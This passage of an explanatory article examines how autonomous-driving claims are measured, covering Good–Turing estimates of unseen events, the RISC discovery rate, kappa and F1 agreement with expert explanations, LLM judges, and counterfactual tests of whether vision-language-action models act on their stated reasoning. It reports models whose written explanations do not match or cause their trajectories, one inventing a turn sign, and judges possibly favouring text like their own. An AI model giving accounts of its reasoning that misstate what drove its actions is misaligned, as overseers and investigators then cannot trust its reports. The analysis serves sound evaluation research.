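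The same effect appears in real data. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, analysed 1,533 short recordings from body-worn sensors. They sorted the recordings by activity (14 states), then also by the sensor's tilt (44 states), and then also by intensity of movement (78 states). With each refinement, a larger share of the recordings fell into states with few examples. In another set of sensor recordings, sorted more finely still, about 95% were in states with fewer than five examples.

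Pal and colleagues got the same 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they conclude that thin coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures depend on how finely the data were divided. Pal and colleagues also present their method as Good–Turing estimation, but their calculations use the observed frequency of each state. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that observed frequencies assign no probability to types missing from the sample. The 95% therefore describes states with few examples, not states missing from the data.

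### When the estimate fails

Good–Turing assumes that events are drawn independently and under the same conditions as the next one, so engineers should count encounters, not video frames. If a camera films one unusual pedestrian for 100 frames, that type appears 100 times and no longer counts as a type seen once. An estimate based on frames could then be close to zero even if every encounter brought something new.

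Like the zero-failure bound, the estimate stops applying when the conditions or the software change. If a fleet logged its 1,000 events between April and September, they can't be used to predict new types in January. Events found by a deliberate search for failures can't be used either, because their frequencies depend on how the search was done rather than on how often such events occur on the road.

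Engineers can also count only the events they notice. If the detector misses a pedestrian and no person or other sensor notices them, the fleet's log has no record of that pedestrian. *STADS* (2018) applies these ecological methods to software testing. It treats each new program behaviour as a species and uses the chance of finding another to help decide when to stop testing. It notes that any assurance this gives covers only the faults the testing tool can detect.

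Published Good–Turing estimates for driving data seem scarce. The Mercedes-Benz method might one day supply suitable records, but it models how often scenarios occur and isn't designed to estimate how many scenario types are missing.

### Why RISC's discovery rate rose from 34% to 98.5%

A figure for failures found can also be hard to interpret. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC), a method for deciding which images to examine when there isn't time to examine them all. Hüger works at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company.

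Hüger asked a language model to suggest risky conditions for pedestrian detection and reduced its suggestions to six slices that simple signals could identify: night, possible occlusion by a vehicle, small or distant pedestrians, blur, glare and crowds. Hüger left out interactions at crosswalks because the available signals couldn't identify them reliably. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights assigned to the slices it falls into.

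He then used three methods to select 200 frames each from a pool of 1,000 real ones, and ran the same small pedestrian detector on each set. The "critical failure discovery rate" is the share of a set's 200 frames that belong to at least one risk slice and contain at least one pedestrian the detector missed.

| Selection method | Critical failure discovery | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.0% | 95.5% |
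| Simple human heuristic | 35.0% | 94.7% |
| Highest risk scores | 98.5% | 87.3% |

Most of the rise from 34.0% to 98.5% follows from the definition of a critical failure. In the pool, 634 frames had a risk score of zero, so only 366 could count as critical failures. A random selection of 200 would contain about 73 of those, so its expected score would be at most about 37%, even if the detector missed someone in every frame. Selection by risk score filled all 200 places with eligible frames, which raised the maximum to 100%.

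Random selection achieved about 93% of its expected maximum, compared with 98.5% for risk-guided selection. A more informative baseline would have been 200 frames drawn at random from the 366 eligible ones, which on these figures would also have scored about 93%.

The detector was also too weak to test whether the method finds rare failures. In the set chosen by the human heuristic, it found only 100 of 1,892 pedestrians, so almost any frame with several people contains a miss. The share of pedestrians missed was lower in the risk-selected frames than in the random ones. Hüger attributes this to the selected frames containing more pedestrians and more cases in which the detector found at least one person, and warns against interpreting it as better robustness.

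Another problem with the scoring is that the tags for occlusion, small pedestrians and crowds come from the detector's own output. If the detector misses everyone in a sharp daytime image, the image gets none of these tags and a risk score of zero, so the worst kind of miss doesn't count as a critical failure. Hüger acknowledges that the tags may share the weaknesses of the detector under test.

Some of the most obvious risks hardly appeared in the pool. Only two frames (0.2%) showed night scenes, and risk-guided selection chose both. Finding no failures on two independent frames would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. Risk-guided selection chose none of the three glare frames, while the human heuristic chose all three. Glare had a weight of 0.11, compared with 0.15 for small pedestrians, which appeared in 249 frames and could have filled all 200 places on their own. Hüger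 explains that glare had a lower weight partly because it was less common in the pool, so a gap in the data also made the condition less likely to be examined.

Hüger writes that the discovery rate isn't an unbiased measure of general performance, and that the study shows how productive the selection was, not how robust the detector is. He proposes that developers publish the result for every slice, with the number of frames supporting it, and say explicitly where the evidence is thin. That would be more useful than the 98.5%. For this study, it would mean reporting almost no evidence about night and none about glare in the risk-selected set.

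### Figures a developer can report

A developer can report what share of a list of edge cases it has tested, provided that the list has a version number and its entries were fixed before testing. Otherwise, finding new failures can raise the percentage. Suppose a developer has tested 190 of the 200 edge cases on its list, then finds 100 more scenarios in simulation where the car fails. Those scenarios have already been tested, so adding them to the list raises coverage from 95% to 96.7% (290 of 300). New entries should go into the next version of the list, and the developer should report separately how many entries the car passed.

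Another usable figure is the number of failures found per unit of test effort, such as per 1,000 simulated runs. It needs a baseline with the same budget and the same chance of counting a failure, which RISC's random selection did not provide. Developers should also group similar failures. For example, two of the three worst scenarios that Hodge and colleagues describe are versions of the same layout, with obstacles clustered densely near the robot's starting point. A fall in this figure may mean that the system has improved, or only that the search keeps testing similar scenarios.

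The developer can also report how often new types of event still appear in ordinary driving, along with the definition of a type, the period covered and the software version. If the 1,000 events in the Good–Turing example took 100,000 miles to collect, an estimate of 3.5% implies a new type about every 2,900 miles. To compare this rate with an acceptance criterion for harm, the developer would need to estimate how many of the new events would end in a collision.

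## How is agreement with expert explanations measured?

The second figure in the invented brochure was "90% agreement with expert explanations". Some driving models now explain their decisions. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, for example, takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and produces a trajectory. Its developer can compare the text with what people said about the same scene. High agreement makes an explanation plausible, meaning that it matches what people would say or look at, but it doesn't show that the stated reason caused the car's action.

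Explanations come in several forms, and each needs its own measure. A model may select reasons from a fixed list, and these reasons are easy to count. It may write free text, and someone has to judge whether "slowing for the cyclist" and "bike ahead" are the same reason. Or it may produce a map of the image regions that mattered, which developers can compare with where people looked or with objects people marked.

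### Who the experts are

The people who write the reference explanations often have no special knowledge of road safety. Berkeley DeepDrive-X (BDD-X), a widely used collection of driving videos, contains explanations by workers recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers had passed a test and knew American driving rules. They explained each video as a driving instructor would, but they had not driven the cars.

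Other studies relied on researchers or students. Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Blocks*, used two researchers, one with expertise in AI and automated vehicles and the other in human factors and transport. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, wrote the expert explanations themselves. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, recorded the gaze of ten university students. None of the three teams asked the driver or a safety engineer for reasons.

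A driver knows what they intended, but may have overlooked a hazard. An annotator who watches the video afterwards already knows what the car did, and may look for a reason that fits. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, found this second problem in a language model that writes explanations for training other models. They gave it 100 difficult scenes, with and without the path the car then took. Two annotators rated every explanation and found serious inventions in 50% of those written with the path and 29% of those written without it. In one case, the model invented a sign requiring a turn. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether people make the same mistake.

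### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. Suppose a model and an expert each give one reason for 100 scenes:

| | Expert: road clear | Expert: something else |
|---|---|---|
| Model: road clear | 80 | 5 |
| Model: something else | 5 | 10 |

They agree in 90 scenes. But both choose "road clear" 85% of the time, so they would often agree even if neither looked at the road. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

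κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who chose at random, but with these frequencies, would both say "road clear" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of scenes and both say "something else" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%. That makes p_e 74.5%, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A program that always printed "road clear" would agree with this expert in 85% of scenes and have a kappa of 0. The brochure's 90% would be only five percentage points above that program's agreement. In the 15 scenes where the expert saw something to respond to, the model agreed in ten.

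Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so results from different test sets are hard to compare. If "road clear" had been right in half the scenes, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The ordinary version also treats all disagreements alike, so mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist counts the same as mistaking a pedestrian for a clear road. Researchers often call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect", but these labels are conventions that don't reflect the consequences of an error.

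For three or more raters, Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula. Its p_o is the average agreement over all pairs of raters, and its p_e comes from how often the raters as a group choose each answer.

### When the experts disagree

Zadeh and colleagues had language models sort the human explanations in BDD-X into 32 driving contexts, such as "pedestrian interaction". Two models labelled each explanation, and a third broke ties. The two experts labelled a sample of about a tenth of the explanations independently, then met to settle their disagreements. The study therefore tests how well language models classify explanations written by people, and no car explains anything in it. But it shows how much an agreement figure depends on the choice of reference:

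| Models compared with | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90.4% | 0.89 |
| Second expert | 79.9% | 0.76 |
| Cases on which the experts agreed | 91.5% | 0.91 |
| "Human consensus" | 60.2% | 0.57 |

The abstract gives the third row as the result, which leaves out every case on which the experts differed. The last row, which gives agreement after the experts' meeting, presumably covers only those disputed cases, because 60.2% is too low to cover all cases. The models matched the first expert in 90.4% of cases and the second in 79.9%, so they must have matched both in at least 70%. The experts already agreed in those cases, so the models would match the consensus label too.

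The results table omits how often the two experts agreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa for the experts and the models together was 0.83, which implies that the experts agreed in roughly 85% of cases. If so, the models matched about 87% of all the final labels. That is modestly below the 91.5% they matched where the experts agreed, but they matched only 60% in the disputed cases, a large drop that a developer who excludes those cases would not see.

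The experts' agreement with each other is also a baseline for judging the models' agreement with them. On these figures, the models matched the first expert more often than the second expert did. If a supplier's model agreed with its experts 90% of the time, that would be impressive if the experts agreed with each other 85% of the time, but much less so if they agreed 99% of the time.

### Scenes with several reasons

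A car may stop for a red light and a pedestrian at once. BDD-OIA, a collection of 22,835 dashboard-camera images, allows for this by letting annotators choose from four actions and 21 reasons and tick all that apply. They ticked about 2.5 reasons per image on average. Researchers score a model's reasons against these labels with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

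Here TP counts reasons that both the model and the annotators ticked, and FP and FN those that only one of them ticked.

*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that first chooses an action and then uses that choice when selecting reasons. Its overall F1 for reasons was 0.551, but the mean of the F1 scores for the individual reasons was only 0.384, because the network did badly on rare reasons. Its F1 was 0.80 for traffic lights but 0.11 for riders in the way, who appear in about 1% of images. A model can therefore have a respectable overall score even if it hardly ever correctly gives a rider as its reason.

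Hosseini Azad and colleagues report no baseline that ignores the image, but their counts are enough to estimate one roughly. The most common reason, "follow traffic", applies to 34% of images. A program that selected the same seven common reasons for every image would have an F1 of about 0.35 over all images pooled. This is not exactly comparable with the score of 0.551, because averaging image by image gives a somewhat different result from pooling, but a program could apparently get a good part of that score without using the image. A standard image network they use for comparison scored 0.331.

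They also propose a joint F1 score, which gives credit for a reason only if the action is right too. They list 33 valid pairs, such as "stop" with "pedestrian", and compare the pairs a model predicts with the pairs in the labels:

overall joint F1 = (1/N) × Σ F1(predicted pairs, labelled pairs)

The sum runs over all N images. A model gets no credit for correctly mentioning a pedestrian if it then drives on, which is a sensible requirement. The new network scored 48.7%, compared with 46.2% for an earlier model called NLE-DM. Its mean over the 33 pairs was about 37%, compared with 32% for NLE-DM.

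Hosseini Azad and colleagues interpret the 48.7% as the share of cases in which the network made the right decision for the right reason, but an average F1 is not a share of cases. Suppose the labels are "stop: traffic light" and "stop: pedestrian", and a model outputs "stop: traffic light" and "stop: car". One output is right, one is wrong and one label is missing, so F1 is 0.5. A model that did this in every image would score 50%, even though it never got all the reasons right and always missed the pedestrian. A model that was entirely right in half the images and entirely wrong in the rest would also score 50%.

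The labels can be wrong as well. In one image, the annotators chose "turn right" where snow, a pavement and a person blocked the way. Hosseini Azad and colleagues argue that the score would have been significantly higher without such errors. But if researchers look for errors only where the model and the labels disagree, every correction raises the model's score, and they miss cases where the model matches a wrong label. Having other people relabel a random sample would be a fairer check and would also show how often annotators agree.

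### Comparing maps with human gaze

Researchers have recorded drivers' gaze for many years, and data sets such as DR(eye)VE contain many recordings from real driving. But drivers can notice a car from the corner of the eye, or look at a cyclist without registering them. In *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (2018), Xia, Zhang and colleagues had several people watch videos of braking events in a laboratory and combined their gaze. In *Looking at the Right Stuff* (2020), Pal, Mondal and Christensen added information about the objects in the scene, because gaze alone can leave out road users that a driver should notice. A model that matched human gaze perfectly would leave out the same road users.

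Wang and Vallejo compare human and model maps with four common measures:

- Pearson correlation (r) shows whether the two maps tend to be high and low in the same places. It runs from −1 to 1.
- Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) is the model map's average value where people looked, in standard deviations above or below the map's mean.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ H × log(H/A), where H and A are the human and model values at each pixel after each map has been scaled to add up to 1. It is 0 for identical maps and penalises a model heavily for ignoring places where people looked.
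- The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a pixel people looked at has a higher value in the model map than one they did not look at. Guessing gives 0.5.

The ten students viewed 33 still images of streets, corridors, parks and other places for ten seconds each. Wang and Vallejo then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 to 25 points where people would look, and blurred these into a map. The correlation, r, averaged 0.515 and ranged from 0.19 to 0.78 across images. The other averages were 0.99 for NSS, 1.77 for KL divergence and 0.806 for AUC. Google's Gemini Pro did better than GPT-4o on every measure except KL divergence, where it was the worst of the four models tested. A developer could therefore change the ranking by choosing a different measure.

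Wang and Vallejo call the model's output risk maps, but they didn't ask anyone to find risks. The students were told that they would later choose the images they liked most and least, and the model was instructed to predict gaze during free viewing. The result shows that these models can predict roughly where people look in a picture, but not that they agree with drivers about danger.

The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, because Wang and Vallejo don't report how a fixed map highlighting the centre of every image would have scored. People tend to look at the middle of a picture, and drivers spend much of their time looking at the road ahead. If an image were divided into 100 equal cells and people looked at ten of them, eight of which lay in a central block of 20, a map highlighting that block would have an AUC of 0.83. These numbers are invented and the real value depends on the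 images, but 0.83 is higher than GPT-4o's 0.806. The instructions also told the model to favour the centre slightly. Nor do Wang and Vallejo report how well the gaze of nine students predicts that of the tenth.

Safety engineers could instead mark the objects that require a response, and developers could measure how much the highlighted region overlaps with them. The marked objects would include a pedestrian whom nobody looked at. The measure has to penalise excess area, as intersection over union does, because a map that highlights the whole image includes every marked object. Hosseini Azad and colleagues also produce maps of the regions that influenced their network, but they assess the maps by inspecting examples and do not calculate overlap.

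### Language models as judges

Free-text explanations are harder to score, and reading thousands of them is slow, so researchers increasingly use another language model to judge them. Gyevnár and colleagues tested a system called AXIS, in which a language model queries a driving simulator, for example about what would have happened without a certain car, and then writes an explanation. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rated the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the researchers' own account. The test used ten simulated scenarios, with up to three questions about each.

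AXIS raised the average correctness rating for all five language models tested, for example from 3.00 to 3.23 for GPT-4.1 and from 3.59 to 4.23 for o4-mini. However, AXIS rewrites its explanation over about five rounds on average, and Gyevnár and colleagues report the version that the judge rated highest for correctness and general quality combined. The models without AXIS had only one attempt, so some of the improvement may come from picking the best of several scores.

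The judge's ratings may also differ from people's. It gave lower scores for general quality to explanations that left out exact times and distances, though a passenger would probably consider these details unnecessary. Gyevnár and colleagues leave a comparison with human ratings to future work.

In another test, the judge had to predict where a vehicle was going. It was right 56% of the time without any explanation. AXIS explanations written by the model DeepSeek-R1 had an average correctness rating of 4.00, but the judge was right 50% of the time when given them. The sample is too small to show that the explanations made the predictions worse, but they were not useful for this task despite their high rating for agreement with experts.

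Huang and colleagues did check their judge, a large model called Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, against people. They randomly selected 200 outputs from several driving models, and two annotators each rated half of them. One of the judge's two tasks was to decide whether the stated driving decision matched the recorded car's speed and direction. On this task it agreed with the annotators in 92.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.84. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so the 92% doesn't come from one very common answer, as it could in the "road clear" example.

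The other task was to rate whether the reasoning was based on the scene, free of invented details, specific and coherent. The rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the annotators' was 0.78, where 1 would mean that both put the outputs in the same order. The 92% is therefore evidence about judging decisions, and a developer shouldn't cite it for the quality of explanations. Only one person rated each output, so the check also can't show whether two people would have agreed with each other more closely than the judge agreed with the annotators.

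The judge may also give higher scores to text that resembles its own. Huang and colleagues trained some of the driving models to imitate text written by the same Qwen model that later judged them. Three of these four imitators scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for reasoning, while the best model trained by trial and error from the same starting point scored 0.66. One of the three, which had not been trained to choose between paths, picked the recorded path from six options less often than the trial-and-error model did (68% against 78%). The imitators may have reasoned better, but Huang and colleagues report the judge's agreement with people only for all 200 outputs together, so a bias towards the imitators could have gone undetected.

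### How the choice of scenes changes the figure

Like a detector's failure rate, overall agreement depends on the mix of test scenes. If most scenes are routine, overall agreement can be high even when agreement in dangerous scenes is poor. Huang and colleagues excluded slow driving and routine straight driving from their 500-scene test, and kept scenes with hard braking, stops and sharp turns. This makes the test more demanding, but its results don't estimate how often a model would agree with people on an ordinary journey. A developer could report agreement separately for routine and dangerous scenes.

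Agreement also tends to be higher when the driving decision is right. Hosseini Azad and colleagues tested the part of their network that selects reasons. Its overall F1 was 0.607 when it was given the annotators' correct actions, and 0.542 when it was given actions predicted by another network, some of which were wrong. A developer who compares explanations only in scenes where the car drove correctly will therefore probably report a higher figure, and will leave out the scenes an accident investigator would most want explained.

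Including those scenes creates a different problem, because the expert usually explains what the car should have done. Suppose a car drives on because it mistakes a pedestrian for a post. An explanation that mentions a post lowers the score because it disagrees with the expert's "pedestrian crossing", although it may be what an engineer needs to know. If the explanation mentions a pedestrian instead, it counts as agreement even though the car drove on, unless the measure also checks the action.

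## Does a matching explanation show why the car acted?

Suppose a driving model outputs "pedestrian ahead, slowing", and the car slows. An expert who watches the video gives the same reason, so the explanation is plausible. But the model also receives the car's recent speed. In recorded driving, a car that has begun to slow usually continues to slow, and a model can learn to extend that trend without responding to the pedestrian. The explanation would then describe the scene correctly but give the wrong cause for the slowing.

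An engineer can check this by changing one input at a time. In this invented example, the results show that the speed history caused the slowing:

| | Car was already slowing | Car was at a steady speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the image | slows | keeps its speed |
| Pedestrian erased | slows | keeps its speed |

The top right cell is the dangerous one, because the model doesn't slow for a pedestrian who appears while the car is travelling steadily. A developer who only compared the model's explanations with experts' explanations could miss this, especially if the car was already braking in most test scenes.

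*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the chipmaker NVIDIA, separates three properties of a model's stated reasoning. The reasoning is grounded if it fits the scene, and action-faithful if the action relies on it. The third property, closed-loop safety, is whether the car stays safe as its own actions change the situation. In the example, "pedestrian ahead" is grounded but not action-faithful. Reasoning can also be action-faithful but not grounded, as when a model brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there.

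### Editing the stated reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four VLA models: AutoVLA, ORION, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. All four write their reasoning before they produce a trajectory. The researchers could therefore replace the text, leave the images and speed history unchanged, and see whether the trajectory moved. They made five kinds of edit:

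- delete: remove the text
- filler: replace it with meaningless symbols of the same length
- swap: insert the decision from another scene
- rewrite: have a language model change the decision, for example from steering right to steering left
- negate: reverse the decision with a fixed template, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on

They measured the average distance between corresponding points on the old and new trajectories. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning and subtracted that response:

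effect = movement after the edit − movement after the paraphrase

If an edit moves the trajectory by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect is the difference, 0.5 metres. The effect was then divided by how far the trajectory moves when the cameras are blanked. If blanking moves it by 2.5 metres, the result is 20%.

The tests used 799 scenes from the DriveLM data set and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. The percentages below are calculated from the published distances.

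| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Movement with cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 0.5% | 8% | 0.7% | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4% | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 0.8% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 m |

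AutoVLA and ORION responded more when the text was removed than when its meaning was changed. ORION's planner uses an internal summary instead of the written words, which may partly explain its weak response. Alpamayo-R1 responded mainly to rewritten decisions, while Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning, by about half a metre on average. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasoning and action varies between models and is often weaker than the text suggests.

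The percentages are hard to interpret. Steering left instead of right around an obstacle might move the car by only a metre, so a complete response could be far below 100%. The distance also doesn't show whether the trajectory moved in the direction the new text called for. Manalu and colleagues caution that a larger effect isn't necessarily better or safer. The share of cases in which the car carried out the edited decision would be more informative.

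Tang and colleagues suggest that in such tests the edited reasoning must still be a realistic input, and that testers should check whether the car does what the text says, such as yielding, instead of expecting an exact path. Deleted text and filler are probably not realistic inputs, so AutoVLA's large responses to them may partly be reactions to unfamiliar input. Many of the other edits contradict the images. If the text is changed to "the road is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should still brake. A weak response to such an edit can therefore be good for safety, even though it makes the text a poor guide to the car's behaviour.

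### Comparing the stated direction with the path

Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited outputs that included a statement that the car would go left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases (93%) on DriveLM and 66 of 74 (89%) on PhysicalAI-AV. The path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 cases (46%) for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 (49%) for Alpamayo-R1, about what a coin toss would give. ORION's outputs included a direction too rarely to assess.

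AutoVLA's path usually matches the text it writes, but most changes to the text's meaning hardly affect the path. One possible reason is that the model receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", which could determine both the text and the path. A match between them therefore doesn't prove that one causes the other.

Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern, but its 46% should be read with some caution. The test measures only which side the path ends on, and a car that moves left around a parked truck and then returns to its lane could end on either side. The median endpoints for "left" and "right" were only 0.01 metres apart for Alpamayo-1.5, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM. The edits also changed decisions about speed, and the model could respond to those even if its steering ignores the text.

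### Erasing the named object

To test whether a pedestrian affected the car's action, an engineer can remove the pedestrian from the image without changing the text. Manalu and colleagues did this with objects cited as reasons for acting in text generated by AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. They used image-editing software to remove each object and traces such as shadows and reflections, then had the model generate new text and a new trajectory. After excluding flawed edits, they had 104 objects for AutoVLA, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 157 for Alpamayo-1.5.

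The new text never cited the erased object as still present, which is evidence that these models describe what the cameras show. But the path didn't always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated plan from moving right around a truck to moving left, while its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They also kept the speed history fixed, so they didn't test whether the speed history explains the slowing better than the named object does.

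Erasing objects tests whether they affect the car's action, while editing text tests whether the action depends on the explanation. A model might slow the car because of a pedestrian and generate its explanation separately, so editing the explanation would not change the action. The explanation would still name the real cause, which is enough for many engineering purposes, but an edit test alone would wrongly make it look unfaithful.

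The pedestrian's role can also be described using the categories in *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026). An object is active if removing it would change the car's behaviour, dormant if it doesn't affect that behaviour now but soon could, and a distractor if it has no plausible influence. A pedestrian waiting on the pavement may be dormant. The explanation "slowing for the pedestrian" would then be false, even though the pedestrian is relevant to safety.

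One benchmark tests whether models can identify which objects are active and predict what would happen if the scene changed. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across the models, these scores had almost no correlation with trajectory accuracy (−0.1). But with only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so a substantial relationship is still possible. A correlation across models also can't show whether any one model's reasoning affects its path.

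Chembu and colleagues also swapped the text directly, and Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory didn't change. They used a single scene, so their result is compatible with the average movement of half a metre that Manalu and colleagues found, which could include many scenes with no movement.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also try to make explanations more faithful. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, one with additional training by trial and error, on 200 samples. The version with more training often produced better trajectories even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse.

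They then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links, including whether the scene description matches the image, whether the stated reason follows from the description, and whether the path matches the stated manoeuvre. They used the results of these checks as a reward when training a driving model. On German roads, 61.4% of that model's explanations were consistent overall, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate trajectories. The model trained with Pinocchio had an average trajectory error about 4% higher.

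Google's Gemini supplied Pinocchio's training labels and scored the final results, so the driving model may partly have learned what Gemini scores highly. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of a sample, depending on the link. Foutter and colleagues stress that consistency is necessary for the faithfulness they want but doesn't guarantee it, because a model can write a consistent explanation and still compute its path in a way the explanation doesn't describe.

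As a harder test, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The new model's path and text both responded, and in a matching way, in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. Foutter and colleagues describe this two-scene difference as a 1.6-fold improvement. The new model's path responded appropriately in 21 scenes, so at least 16 of those lacked a matching reason in the text. None of the models had been trained on AI-generated images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the results as indicating only the direction of the effect.

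### Making the planner use named concepts

An explanation is most closely tied to the car's action when it is part of the calculation that chooses the action. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) modifies a planner so that it scores each possible path using only a set of named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". In simulation, the modified planner's driving scores stayed within 1% of the original's. The researchers then tested it in a real car on closed courses.

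At one spot the car kept braking beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the cause. The planner's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still braked in the same place with almost the same concept readings, so the planner's explanation was closer to the truth than the driver's, even though it was less plausible.

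In another test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the "close to cyclist" concept stayed below 1%. The team later found that the learned planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider, but a separate rule-based system had overridden it. An expert watching the car would have written "stopping for the cyclist", which correctly describes what the whole car did but not what its planner did.

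The concept names still need checking. Average precision was only 23%, so the planner's concept labels were usually wrong for the scene. The score does affect the choice of path, but a score labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" may respond to something else, as it did beside the cone.

### Testing saliency maps

Saliency maps, which mark the image regions that supposedly mattered, need tests of their own. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes testing them by replacing the network's learned values with random ones and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. A second test compares the original map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from some methods, including Guided Backpropagation,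 didn't depend on the network's learned values or its training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to detectors.

A map that passes may still highlight pixels the detector did not rely on. To check, testers delete the most strongly highlighted pixels first and plot the detector's score as it falls. The area under this curve is the deletion score, and a lower deletion score means a more faithful map. Deleting pixels by blacking them out can make an image unlike anything in the training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study in breast imaging, notes that replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort the results.

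*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) reports another problem. Florez-Zela tested one pedestrian detector on 300 pedestrians from each of two driving data sets, PIE and JAAD. The deletion score rose with the detector's original confidence, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.82. This is largely built into the measure. If confidence falls to zero in a straight line from 0.8 for one detection and from 0.2 for another, the first has four times the area under its curve, and so four times the deletion score, even if both maps are equally good. Since a lower score counts as more faithful, weak detections appear to have the more faithful explanations.

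When Florez-Zela compared detections of similar strength, the maps were still 0.034 to 0.048 less faithful on PIE than on JAAD in the middle of the range. He concludes that developers should validate explanations separately for each operating domain, and that these gaps aren't safety margins. The study compares two mapping methods, with average scores of 0.112 and 0.350, but has no baseline in which pixels are deleted at random. Even a perfectly faithful map would only show which pixels the detector used to find the pedestrian, not whether the pedestrian made the car brake.

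### What the standards ask of an explanation

ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain of cause and effect. For example, low sun exposes a weakness in a detector, the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner treats the road as clear, and the car fails to brake. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA argue that many popular explanation methods can't produce such a chain, however well they work. SHAP, for instance, gives each input a share of the credit for an output. It might rank brightness first and distance second, but the ranking doesn't show what led to what.

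They derived 19 criteria from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 and assigned them to seven stages of development and use. They then scored six methods:

- SHAP
- GradCAM, which produces saliency maps
- counterfactual explanations, which show what change to the input would alter the output
- structural causal models, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects
- causal tracing
- the reasons a VLA model writes

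A method gets two points for each criterion its type of output can satisfy, one for each it can partly satisfy and none for the rest. For hazard identification, structural causal models scored 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method scored 3, a gap of (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. The gap was 50% for data management and for incident investigation. Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods structurally required where the gap is at least 30%, which is true only of these three stages.

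This result depends on how Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards. They interpret "causal" evidence as evidence about what would happen if someone intervened, and acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They also did the scoring themselves and haven't yet tested it with outside raters. Another objection is that the standard requires the safety analysis to identify the chain, but doesn't require a single tool to output all of it. A ranked list could help engineers find one link, which they could then confirm by experiment. Priyadershi and colleagues accept such lists as supporting evidence, but not as the main causal evidence.

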